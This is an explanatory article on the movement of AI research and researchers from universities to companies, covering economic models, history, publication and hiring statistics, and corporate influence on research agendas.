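# Industry and Academia in AI Research: Who Sets the Agenda, and What Universities Can Contribute to Safety

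## How did AI research come to be divided between universities and companies?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems for tasks people associate with human intelligence, such as using language, recognising images and learning from examples. Universities and companies do most of the research. Universities train the researchers and write most of the papers. Companies employ most of the researchers and build almost all of the leading systems. They range from Google and Meta to specialised laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nonprofits and government bodies do a smaller share of the research. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much work AI systems can do on their own, and Ai2, another nonprofit, builds models and publishes how it made them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities.

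This research mainly produces models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. Training requires computing power, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes its weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run, study or retrain it. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals that nobody intended. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what people intend.

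### What each side rewards

Academics advance by publishing. Papers bring citations, which help them win grants and posts. The most valuable reward is tenure, a permanent appointment that lets a professor pick unfashionable questions without risking the job. Academics also teach, and their students go on to work in both universities and companies. A company funds research because it expects products and revenue, so it decides case by case whether to publish. Secrecy keeps a discovery from rivals, but openness can attract scientists who want their names on papers and get outsiders to improve the company's software for free.

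Universities and companies reward researchers differently, even when both produce papers and code. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) reviews earlier sociology in which academics treat code as a way to get papers published, while in companies good code earns its writer a reputation and the employer money. Houssard then compared the two groups across about 9,000 AI papers with accompanying code, and found that their practices differed greatly. Mixed teams worked more like companies, and had more success with both their papers and their code.

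### Freedom against direction

Economists long justified public spending on university research by pointing to spillovers. Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that firms spend too little on basic research because others will copy their discoveries and capture part of the value, so the public has to make up the difference. This justifies a subsidy but doesn't explain why it should go to universities rather than company laboratories.

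Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, gave what has become the standard answer. They set spillovers aside, assumed that a firm could buy and own an idea at any stage, and looked at who controls the scientist. Universities promise scientists the freedom to choose their own projects and methods. Firms cannot credibly promise this, because an owner who sees a more profitable use of a scientist's time will order the scientist to switch. Scientists value this freedom, so they accept lower pay where they have it.

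In the model, a line of research has a fixed number of stages and yields a product worth *V* only if every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative that may be more enjoyable but does nothing for the product. The scientist prefers the practical approach with probability *α*. A university pays a wage *R*, equal to what the scientist could earn in another occupation, and lets the scientist choose, so the stage succeeds with probability *αp*. A firm insists on the practical approach, which raises the probability to *p*. But the firm has to offer a wage of *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*, where *z* is the extra pay that would make up for doing the less attractive work.

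At the last stage, the firm gains (1 − *α*)*pV* by giving orders and pays (1 − *α*)*z* extra in wages, so it does better than the university whenever *pV* is greater than *z*. One stage earlier, success brings only the right to attempt the last stage, which is worth less than *V* because the last stage may fail and its researchers must be paid. The value of success falls again with each earlier stage, while *z* stays the same. Far enough from the market, the university does better, so the optimal order is always universities first and firms afterwards.

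Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that will be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages. At stage ten, the scientists' pay should not matter. At stage one, a success is worth about $10 million if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine stages will all succeed, so it starts to matter whether a scientist costs $200,000 or $100,000 a year.

Moving an idea into a firm too early can therefore reduce its chance of reaching the market. In a worked example with eight stages, the best policy keeps the first three in universities and gives the line of research a 7.8% chance of reaching the market. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance drops to 4.4%, because at company wages the firm hires only about two scientists for the second stage. (The example sets the academic wage at zero, which biases the comparison in favor of universities.) The example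 also leaves out the new lines of research that academics sometimes open when they stray from the practical task. A firm that owns the idea will usually steer its staff away from work so far from a payoff. The model thus predicts that an idea will lead to a narrower range of later ideas in a firm than in a university. Aghion and colleagues had only suggestive evidence for this prediction. In a study they cite, one of 49 venture-backed firms changed its core line of business.

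AI has a wage gap between universities and companies, but it looks too big to fit this explanation fully. Aghion and colleagues rely on a study of biology PhDs with several job offers each, which estimated that they accepted roughly 20–30% less salary in exchange for freedom. *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares an average of $113,000 for American computer science professors with $335,000 for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta. The two groups differ, and the second figure is total compensation rather than salary. Even so, a threefold gap is unlikely to reflect lost freedom alone; companies are also bidding against one another for scarce people.

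A more serious problem with applying the model to AI is that it treats scientists' pay as the only cost of research. AI research also needs compute, sometimes in enormous quantities, and a scientist who wants to study very large AI models may have more freedom at the company that owns the computers. If so, the desire for freedom draws scientists into companies, whereas in the model it leads them to accept lower pay at universities.

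### From Dartmouth to Toronto

Histories usually date the field to a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in 1956. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) requested funding for ten men to work for two months in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Two of the four proposers worked at universities. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, and Marvin Minsky had a fellowship at Harvard. The other two worked in corporate research. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped to design IBM's 701 computer, managed information research at IBM. They acknowledged that existing computers might be too slow and too small, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity"; people did not yet know how to write programs that made full use of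 it. If they were right, a university department could compete with any company in AI research.

In the United States, the federal government provided the vast majority of university research funds in computing, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). Some of the money for AI came from the military. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* reports that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI laboratory in 1963 with support from ARPA, the US defence department's research agency, but it is an unsigned online history and so a weak source for this detail.

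Corporate laboratories continued to do research alongside universities, including basic research. Aghion and colleagues cite a US National Science Foundation survey that credited private enterprises with more than 22% of the country's basic research between 1993 and 1997. In AI, however, universities produced more notable machine-learning models each year than companies did until 2014, by Stanford HAI's count. A model counts as notable if it stands out for its performance, historical importance or citations.

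A University of Toronto team ended this period in 2012, when Professor Geoffrey Hinton and his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered an international image-recognition contest with a neural network. A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that learns the strength of the connections from examples. The idea was old (the Dartmouth proposal lists it among its topics), and most of the field had lost interest in it. With five guesses per picture, the Toronto entry, AlexNet, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. These figures come from *연봉 격차 넘어 GPU·데이터까지… 최전선 AI 연구도 기업 중심으로*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo about how researchers moved into companies.

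That same year the three men incorporated a company, DNNresearch, which had no other staff and no product. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then an independent London start-up, all bid for it. According to Segye Ilbo, Hinton and his students stopped the auction at $44 million, though they could have had more, because they preferred to work at Google. Google announced the purchase in March 2013 and did not disclose the price. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to the company, while Hinton kept his professorship and divided his time. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) describes this arrangement and mentions a recent gift of $600,000 from Google to his group. The university's president used the occasion to praise free inquiry for leading to applications "no one could have imagined, much less requisitioned".

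That is close to the argument of Aghion and colleagues, but the sale to Google came earlier than their timetable suggests, when this line of research was still in its infancy. Their model partly explains the timing, because the handover should come earlier when the final product is worth more or when scientists mind company work less. Google expected a great deal from neural networks, and Hinton gave up little freedom by going there half the time. The rest of the explanation is compute, which Google could offer on a scale that no university could. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else’s".

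### Open laboratories and shared professors

Facebook followed in December 2013, announcing at NIPS, a leading academic conference, that Yann LeCun, another veteran of neural networks, would head its new research centre (Braun, 2014). The laboratory, later known as FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), resembled a university department in many ways. Its researchers published their results and gave away software, including PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks that universities adopted widely.

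Other companies hired professors through joint appointments, which let them keep working for their universities. In 2014 DeepMind, by then part of Google, hired all seven founders of two Oxford start-ups, Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory. Three were professors who kept their Oxford posts, and, according to Segye Ilbo, the university received several million dollars for research. In 2016 Apple bought Turi, which grew out of a University of Washington project. Turi's founder, Carlos Guestrin, became Apple's head of machine learning, and the university received a $1 million endowment for a chair in his name. These sums were small compared with the roughly $8.5 billion that technology firms spent on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010, according to figures from the data firm Quid in *Million-dollar babies* (2016).

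In the biology study behind the 20–30% figure, scientists accepted lower pay in exchange for being allowed to publish and choose their questions, which suggests that a company granting these freedoms gets something in return. Aghion and colleagues also considered such firms, citing 3M and Google, which let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. In an extension of the model, a manager has to spend effort to learn enough about a project to direct it. While the payoff is remote, the effort is hardly worthwhile, and scientists mostly do as they like. As the payoff approaches, the manager looks more closely and gives more orders, and the firm cannot commit in advance to preventing this.

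### The transformer, and the end of open publication

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that takes in a whole passage of text at once and learns which words are relevant to which others. It is the "T" in OpenAI's GPT models and the basis of nearly all later language models. An idea so general and so far from any particular product should have come from a university, if research starts in universities and moves to companies later.

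The transformer probably came from Google because the company had spent years hiring researchers from universities and gave them enough freedom to try things. Compute does not explain it, since Stanford HAI puts the cost of Google's first transformer model at less than $1,000, which almost any university laboratory could have afforded, though the figure presumably leaves out salaries and failed attempts. Compute mattered later, when developers found that transformers kept improving as they grew. Google used almost $200 million worth of computing for Gemini Ultra, its leading 2023 model, about 200,000 times as much as for the first transformer. By then, the Dartmouth proposal's remark about machine capacity no longer held for anyone who wanted to build a frontier model.

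Google had published the transformer, and competitors used it. Once language models became products, companies had more to lose commercially by sharing such work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it issued a long technical report on the model's performance but withheld its size, training data and compute, citing both competition and safety. Other laboratories followed. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) says that DeepMind no longer publishes the technical details of its leading models, and that it holds papers back for six months and reviews them more strictly to protect its competitive position. It also says that Meta, formerly Facebook, had announced drastic cuts to FAIR.

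The essay argues in favor of universities, was written by people who run a university institute, and omits the companies that still release models with open weights. But its account of the leading laboratories matches what the extended model of Aghion and colleagues would predict, which is that a firm gives researchers freedom while profits are distant and withdraws it as they get closer. The model does not account for OpenAI's other reason for secrecy, which is that a full recipe for a powerful system would help academics study its dangers but would help anyone who wants to build one without safeguards just as much.

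## How far has AI research moved into companies, and what is lost when researchers go?

How far AI research has moved into companies depends on what one counts, because a company that publishes less still builds models, hires scientists and files patents. Industry builds nearly all of the notable models and employs about two-thirds of the researchers, but publishes a much smaller share of the papers.

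### Models, papers, patents and people

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Companies built 87 of them on their own, universities built one, and companies and universities built five together. The other two came from other kinds of organisation.

The shares depend slightly on how joint work is counted. Companies alone made 87 of the 95 models, or 91.6%. Including the five collaborations with universities raises industry's total to 92, or 96.8%, and universities' total from one to six, or from 1.1% to 6.3%. Tsinghua University in Beijing helped make four of the year's models.

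Epoch AI's criteria may favour companies, because advancing the state of the art often takes more compute than a university can afford. Citations take years to accumulate, so Epoch AI may yet add academic models from 2025, but it would have to add a great many to change the balance between companies and universities.

Universities still write most AI papers. Stanford HAI counted roughly 258,000 English-language AI papers from 2024. Of those with known author affiliations, 68.1% came from academia, 12.4% from government institutions, 11.5% from companies and 4.6% from nonprofits. In the United States, the company share was higher, at about a quarter.

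Universities also lead among the 100 most-cited papers of each year. Papers by companies alone fell from 19 of the 100 in 2022 to six in 2024. The drop is consistent with the growing secrecy of the leading laboratories, but it involves few papers, and the 2024 ranking will change as papers gather more citations. Companies also contribute through joint papers. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, as many as Stanford.

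In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) measured industry's share of AI researchers, patents and papers in the United States. Between 2001 and 2019, its share of researchers rose from 48% to 68% and its share of patents from 86% to 95%, but its share of papers rose only from 27% to 32%. By 2019, academics published about four and a half times as many papers per person as other researchers, up from two and a half times in 2001.

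Akcigit and colleagues count every employer outside higher education as "industry", including hospitals and nonprofits, so the 68% overstates the share who work for technology companies. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found that more than 45% of papers at major computer science conferences had at least one author from industry. A stricter definition of an industry paper would give a lower figure.

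| What is counted | Place and date | Industry's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, including joint ones | World, 2025 | 96.8% | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models by companies alone | World, 2025 | 91.6% | Stanford HAI |
| AI patents | United States, 2019 | 95% | Akcigit and colleagues |
| AI researchers | United States, 2019 | 68% | Akcigit and colleagues |
| Conference papers with any industry author | World, to 2023 | over 45% | Miserocchi and colleagues |
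| AI papers | United States, 2019 | 32% | Akcigit and colleagues |
| AI papers | World, 2024 | 11.5% | Stanford HAI |

### Who goes, and what companies pay

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) documents industry's growing dominance of both the inputs and outputs of AI research. But much of the earlier work relied on surveys or publication records, and publication records don't track researchers after they join a company and stop publishing.

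Akcigit and colleagues got around this by matching published researchers to confidential US Census Bureau records of their employers and earnings. They counted people as AI researchers if they published most often in AI or a closely related area, such as computer vision or data science. This gave them 42,000 researchers, whom they could follow from 2001 to 2021 even if they stopped publishing.

Pay for top researchers has risen much faster in industry than in academia. In 2001, a researcher at the 99th percentile earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in academia. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars, so the gap had grown from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The true gap is probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised stock options. At the 90th percentile, industry pay rose from $236,300 to $517,300, while academic pay rose only from $183,500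 to $185,700.

Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, though professors did not necessarily take large pay cuts. The field grew quickly, and Akcigit and colleagues think a rising share of its academics were doctoral students and adjunct teachers, who earn less. Across all subjects, average faculty salaries hardly changed. Companies have continued to pay well since the study's data ended. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) cites data from May 2026 in which fairly junior posts at AI laboratories can pay $300,000 a year or more, and senior researchers can earn up to $925,000.

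Young researchers are much more likely to leave than older ones. Among academics under 40, the share who left each year rose from 3.1% at the start of the period to 6.6% in 2021. For those aged 40 and over, it rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. Many of the younger people who left were probably not professors. The data include people from their first published paper onward, so a doctoral student on a university's payroll who graduates and joins Google counts as an academic who has left.

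After 2017, the increase among the under-40s came entirely from moves to firms with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business. The share moving to such firms each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link this to the transformer, which large companies had the data and computers to exploit. The explanation is plausible, but only the timing supports it. Google, founded in 1998, would also have entered this category in 2018 if the study measured each firm's age at the time of the move, which may explain part of the rise.

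Many new PhDs never take an academic job. Miserocchi and colleagues followed about 150,000 people who had published at 89 computer science conferences, using the education and job histories these people had posted online. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 61% worked in academia three years later, and 26% had a tenure-track post. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 47% and 15%. Over the same period, the share working for one of six large technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. The shift was slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 departments, so companies were also hiring people universities wanted.

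The change is larger for PhDs in AI. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives figures from an earlier AI Index. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs went to companies and about 41% to universities. By 2022, 70.7% went to companies and 20% to universities.

### How a publication leads to a company job

A researcher with many AI papers is more likely to join a large technology firm. That alone doesn't show that the papers led to the job, since someone who wants to work at Google may choose a topic Google likes and submit to the conferences where it recruits. The ideal test would be to publish papers at random and see which authors the firms hired.

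Miserocchi and colleagues came close to this with the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences. Since 2017, ICLR has made every submission public, including rejected papers, with the referees' scores and the editors' decisions. Three or four referees score each paper from 1 to 10, where 6 means marginal acceptance. Editors accept most papers that average above 6.5 and reject most that average below 5, but decisions on papers in between are hard to predict. NeurIPS, another leading conference, reviewed some of its 2014 submissions twice, and the second editor rejected about 60% of the papers the first had accepted.

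The researchers began with about 18,000 first-time ICLR submitters who did not already work for one of the six firms. The conference had accepted papers from 5,826 of them and rejected papers from 11,963. Comparing the two groups directly would be unfair because the accepted authors had written better papers. The most common referee score averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected authors.

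In effect, Miserocchi and colleagues compared accepted authors with similar authors who were unlucky to be rejected. They estimated each author's probability of acceptance, *p*, from the referees' scores and the author's age, sex, education, earlier jobs and earlier publications. They then weighted each rejected author by *p*/(1 − *p*), so a rejected author with an 80% chance of acceptance counts as four people, and one with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. They chose the probabilities so that the weighted group of rejected authors matched the accepted authors on average in all these characteristics.

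Finally, they looked at how employment in each group changed, a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (*A*after − *A*before) − (*R*after − *R*before)

Here *A* is the share of accepted authors who work for one of the six firms, and *R* is the weighted share of rejected authors who do. Subtracting the change in *R* removes changes that would have happened in both groups anyway, such as those from a general hiring boom. The method assumes that, without the conference's decision, the two groups would have kept changing in parallel.

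Acceptance raised the chance of working for one of the six firms by 2.9 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after the PhD), reaching 9.4 points by the third year. Among academics in longer-term jobs, it was only about 2 points. These estimates are fairly imprecise and come from about 5,700 authors whose careers the researchers could follow for the full nine years. Even after weighting, accepted papers had average scores 0.38 points higher than rejected ones, so a little of the effect may reflect better papers rather than luck.

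Acceptance seems to have affected men's and women's careers differently. Among students and postdocs, it moved men towards the six firms but had no such lasting effect on women, who instead became about 7 percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track post one to two years later. The study included only 728 women at this career stage, so the result is tentative, but it agrees with the census records. Akcigit and colleagues found that over two decades the female share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in academia and from 19% to 23% in industry.

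### What researchers stop publishing

Akcigit and colleagues studied how researchers' output changes when they leave academia by comparing academics who went to industry with those who moved between universities. This is fairer than comparing leavers with colleagues who stayed, because people who change jobs may differ from those who don't. The study covered moves between 2004 and 2018 and compared people of the same age in the same field and year. It included only leavers who then spent at least four years outside academia, and it excluded the year just before each move, when a job search can disrupt people's work.

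Three years after the move, researchers who had left for companies published about 65% fewer papers and obtained 530% more patents than expected from the comparison group. Before the move, they averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the change amounts to about 1.4 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents a year, or roughly four papers lost for each patent gained. The patent estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about twice the original rate to about 18 times that rate. The interval for papers runs from a fall of 57% to a fall of 71%.

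Miserocchi and colleagues studied the same question for the six large firms, in an analysis separate from the ICLR comparison. They tracked the conference papers of about 30,000 researchers for five years before and after their first recorded move, which was either to one of these firms or to a tenure-track post. In the year before the move, researchers who joined the six firms averaged 0.21 AI papers and 0.28 papers in other areas of computer science. (These figures are much lower than those of Akcigit and colleagues because they include only papers at the 89 conferences.) Five years after the move, the researchers at the firms were publishing 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas, relative to the change among the new tenure-track academics.

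From these results, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record, along with 1,978 papers in other areas. They don't show the arithmetic, but they appear to have applied the fifth-year loss per person, about 0.10 AI papers and 0.18 other papers a year, to about 10,700 researchers at the six firms. Dividing each total by the unrounded loss per person gives between 10,600 and 10,800 people. The missing AI papers would equal only about 0.4% of the world's AI papers in 2024, but they would have appeared at selective conferences, so that percentage probably understates the loss.

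After moving to the six firms, researchers became about 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that was cited within three years, but slightly more likely than the new academics to publish an AI paper among the most-cited tenth. Their chance of publishing such a highly cited paper fell in other areas of computer science, especially databases, security, robotics and the study of how people use computers. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that fewer independent researchers will be left to examine whether robots behave safely or whether AI systems protect personal data.

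### How far to trust the estimates

Researchers who join the six firms tend to publish more and more before they move, especially in AI. Some may be working unusually hard to attract an offer. Others may have had a run of luck with referees that would have ended wherever they worked, which is quite plausible because the ICLR results show that firms hire people after acceptances that depend partly on chance. In either case, the study would attribute to the firms a fall in output that was coming anyway. Miserocchi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may work harder before a move, but they point out that the error could also run the other way, because a researcher whose output was rising quickly might have kept improving at a university.

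Akcigit and colleagues found no such rise before the move, so the large drop in papers doesn't depend on leavers having had an unusually good year beforehand. Their leavers, who went to every kind of employer, had been publishing 2.09 papers a year, against 3.39 for academics who changed universities. They had also been earning over a third less, which again suggests that many were early in their careers. The average leaver was not one of academia's most prolific authors, whereas the six firms were hiring from a stronger group.

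The figure of 1,050 papers also assumes that people who joined the six firms would otherwise have published as much as new tenure-track academics. They could not all have become professors. Only 15% of the 2020 PhD graduates had a tenure-track post three years later, and universities would not have created thousands more if the six firms had stopped hiring. Many of these researchers would have joined smaller companies or left research, and would have published little there too. The estimate is therefore better read as the difference in publications between two career paths than as the number of papers universities would gain if the large firms hired nobody.

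Both studies probably understate the loss because their data are old. Akcigit and colleagues studied moves that ended in 2018, when Google and Facebook still encouraged their researchers to publish. Miserocchi and colleagues included publications up to 2023, but most of the papers in their data predate large language models, and their six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. A researcher who leaves a university for a leading laboratory in 2026 may well publish less than the people in either study did.

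It is harder to decide whether the lost papers were worth more than what replaced them. Akcigit and colleagues deliberately make no claim about the best division of researchers between universities and companies. A patent gives its owner exclusive rights, but it also discloses the invention. A product that millions of people use may do more good than several papers that few people read. Company researchers also produce much that patents don't cover, such as software, data and methods their employers keep secret.

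Pay roughly measures what the work is worth to an employer. The earnings of academics who left for companies rose 63% more than those of academics who changed universities, so companies evidently expected to benefit a great deal. But salaries don't reflect the spillovers that Nelson and Arrow described, which are a large part of a paper's value. The studies show a large transfer from open to private knowledge, but not whether society as a whole gains or loses by it.

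### Students and new ideas

When a professor leaves, a university also loses a teacher and a supervisor. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Gofman and Jin studied what happened after technology firms hired AI professors away. According to Miserocchi and colleagues' summary, students at the affected universities went on to found fewer start-ups. This is a significant loss for companies too, since some of the missing start-ups would have become their suppliers, competitors or acquisitions, as the Toronto, Oxford and Washington companies did. However, the number of start-ups is a narrow measure of education, because students might have chosen a salaried job at a large firm however much they had learned.

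In *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers*, Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) analyzed the content of researchers' papers and found that scholars who moved to industry produced work that was less novel. An earlier version of the research found that their citations rose temporarily after the move. Liang and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern across the two sectors, as academics' papers were more novel and companies' papers were more heavily cited.

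These results fit Aghion and colleagues' prediction that research in firms will be narrower, but they cover only published work. If a company keeps its most original work secret and lets its staff publish the rest, its researchers will look less inventive than they are. Novelty could also fall because researchers gain access to more compute, which makes improving large existing systems more attractive than looking for alternatives. Whether companies' money and priorities influence which topics researchers study is a separate question.

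### The professors leaving in 2026

In July 2026, The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of the article, reports that observers think the true number is higher. 爱范儿 calls it a rough count. The figure includes both people who gave up their professorships and people who still hold them, some of whom are on leave and may return, so not all of them are permanent losses.

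The Atlantic's count of eighty people is small compared with the movement in the census records. Akcigit and colleagues had about 12,000 academic AI researchers in their sample around 2020, and an annual departure rate of 3.4% would mean about 400 leavers a year. The Atlantic's count matters because these people are harder for a department to replace than graduating students. Anthropic, for example, hired the head of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley. The companies have also hired economists, physicists and philosophers.

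TuttoTech reports fewer teachers, cancelled courses and fewer chances for students to work with leading researchers. In a passage about the laboratories' present secrecy, it also mentions a 65% fall in publications among people who leave academia. That figure matches one from Akcigit and colleagues, who studied moves between 2004 and 2018, so it cannot measure the effect of later secrecy.

Departures can also weaken research on models with open weights. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, an article by 张 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who joined Meta in July 2026. One of his doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, fears that losing such people to companies with closed models will leave Western countries less able to compete with China's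 open models. Her concern is reasonable, although it is too early to know how much of this work will stop.

Most accounts of why professors leave begin with pay and compute. TuttoTech adds research budgets and cuts in public funding. Some researchers need a company to do their work. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind because she needed data, compute and a budget for safety research on frontier models, according to 爱范儿. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning his field's most prestigious award, as Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. Researchers like these complicate the idea of a brain drain, because they may do more for AI safety inside a company than outside it. But they can no longer judge their employer's work as outsiders.

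That loss is also a reason for researchers to stay at universities. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as the labs draw professors and students away, society risks losing the expertise to govern what the labs build. Another reason to stay is the freedom to choose one's own questions, which becomes more valuable as companies grow more secretive. Some academics combine a university post with outside work. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held a second job outside higher education between 2017 and 2021, up from 9.9% over the previous 16 years. The true share is higher, because their records leave out most consulting.

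A leave of absence lets a professor work at a company without giving up a university post, and in principle the university gets back someone who knows how the largest systems work. But Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that he expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI laboratories to stay there, because it would be very hard to give up such powerful resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students. The census records partly support his view, since about 70% of the researchers who left academia were still in industry within five years. However, many of them were young and, unlike tenured professors on leave, had no permanent post to return to.

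## Does company money decide which questions get studied?

Companies can influence AI research at universities without hiring anyone away. They give grants, sponsor conferences, write software that academics depend on, and offer jobs that many students want. Any of these could change a field's research agenda, the set of questions it treats as worth funding, publishing and rewarding. Companies also decide what their own researchers may publish. There is good evidence that companies do all of these things, and some evidence that their research covers fewer topics than university research. It is much harder to show that academics would have studied different questions without the money.

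### How companies can reach academics

A grant is the most direct way to influence what an academic studies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the published records of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for money from 14 large technology firms. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, and 77 of these (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the firms. When they also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, the share with a financial link rose to 84%.

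These percentages leave out the professors who disclosed too little. For grants and awards, there were 118 of them, so the true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had taken money from the firms, to 73%, if all of them had. The count also gives a small early-career award the same weight as a grant that funds a whole laboratory.

Abdalla and Abdalla worried most about professors who study the ethics of AI, because governments rely on academics for advice. Among professors with known funding and at least one paper on ethics or fairness, 19 of 33 (58%) had received money from the firms. That is higher than the 52% for all computer science professors, but the same as the share for those who work on AI (48 of 83). The firms seem to have funded AI researchers in general, without singling out the ethicists.

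Companies can also define a topic and invite proposals. Amazon, for example, joined the US National Science Foundation in funding a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that academics will adapt their proposals to suit a sponsor even if the sponsor never asks. They also think technology companies favour research that treats social problems as technical ones.

Sponsorship gives companies a presence at the conferences where a field sets its priorities. From 2015, at least two of the 14 firms were top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS every year, and in later years more than five were. Between 2015 and 2019, every NeurIPS workshop on ethics except one had an organiser who worked for one of the firms or had recently done so. The exception featured four heads of AI from big banks. Workshop organisers choose speakers and topics, so who employs them probably matters more than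 who sponsors the conference.

Even so, sponsors don't seem to control what a conference accepts. Google sponsored FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, in all three years that Abdalla and Abdalla checked. In 2022, FAccT published *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), which strongly criticizes corporate power in AI research.

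Companies can influence research through free software, without funding it. Many academics use Meta's PyTorch, and a method that it supports is much easier to try than one that needs new code. Hardware has a similar effect, as Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) explain in *A narrowing of AI research?* Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, succeeded partly because it ran well on graphics chips designed for video games. Its success then brought in money for more data and better computers, which made it even more attractive.

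Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, also influence what researchers work on, because a higher score is easy to publish. Birhane and colleagues complain that researchers reuse the same test data for years, even when it represents real conditions poorly. Companies with more compute can often score higher, but they did not create all the tests. For example, academics assembled the images for the contest that AlexNet won in 2012.

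The prospect of a job may influence students' choice of research topics more than any grant. Miserocchi and colleagues found that an accepted ICLR paper makes a student more likely to join a large technology firm, which gives students a reason to choose topics that the conference and the firms favour, though the study did not measure whether they do. Joint appointments may create similar pressure among senior researchers. The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, has had a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia on its faculty, and received about a third of its money from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla criticise it for saying little about the ethical questions its funders raise, though they accept that the money may not be the reason.

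### What companies let their own researchers publish

Inside a company, managers can control the research agenda openly. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, leaked documents showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers and to consult its policy and public relations teams before publishing on certain topics. Google also opposed publication of a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left in the dispute that followed. Klinger and colleagues say both were dismissed, but Google said Gebru had resigned.

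More recent restrictions seem to have more to do with competition. The six-month delays and stricter reviews that Stanford HAI reported at Google DeepMind in 2025 protect technical methods from rivals, but the delays also keep useful results from academics. Rules about tone make published research seem more favorable to a company's products. Both kinds of restriction make published papers, the source of almost all the evidence on research agendas, a less reliable guide to what companies are working on.

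### Do companies study a narrower range of topics?

Klinger and colleagues measured the variety of topics in AI research using arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They downloaded 1.84 million papers on all subjects, from the site's early years to August 2020, and picked out those on AI. They then used a program to identify topics, such as medical imaging or recommendation systems, by grouping words that tend to appear together. After they removed the vague topics, more than 550 remained.

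A diversity index turns the shares of these topics into a single number. Suppose a field has four topics, each with 25% of the papers. The chance that two papers picked at random are on the same topic is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the chance rises to 0.70² + 3 × 0.10², or 0.52. This sum of squares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and a higher value means less diversity.

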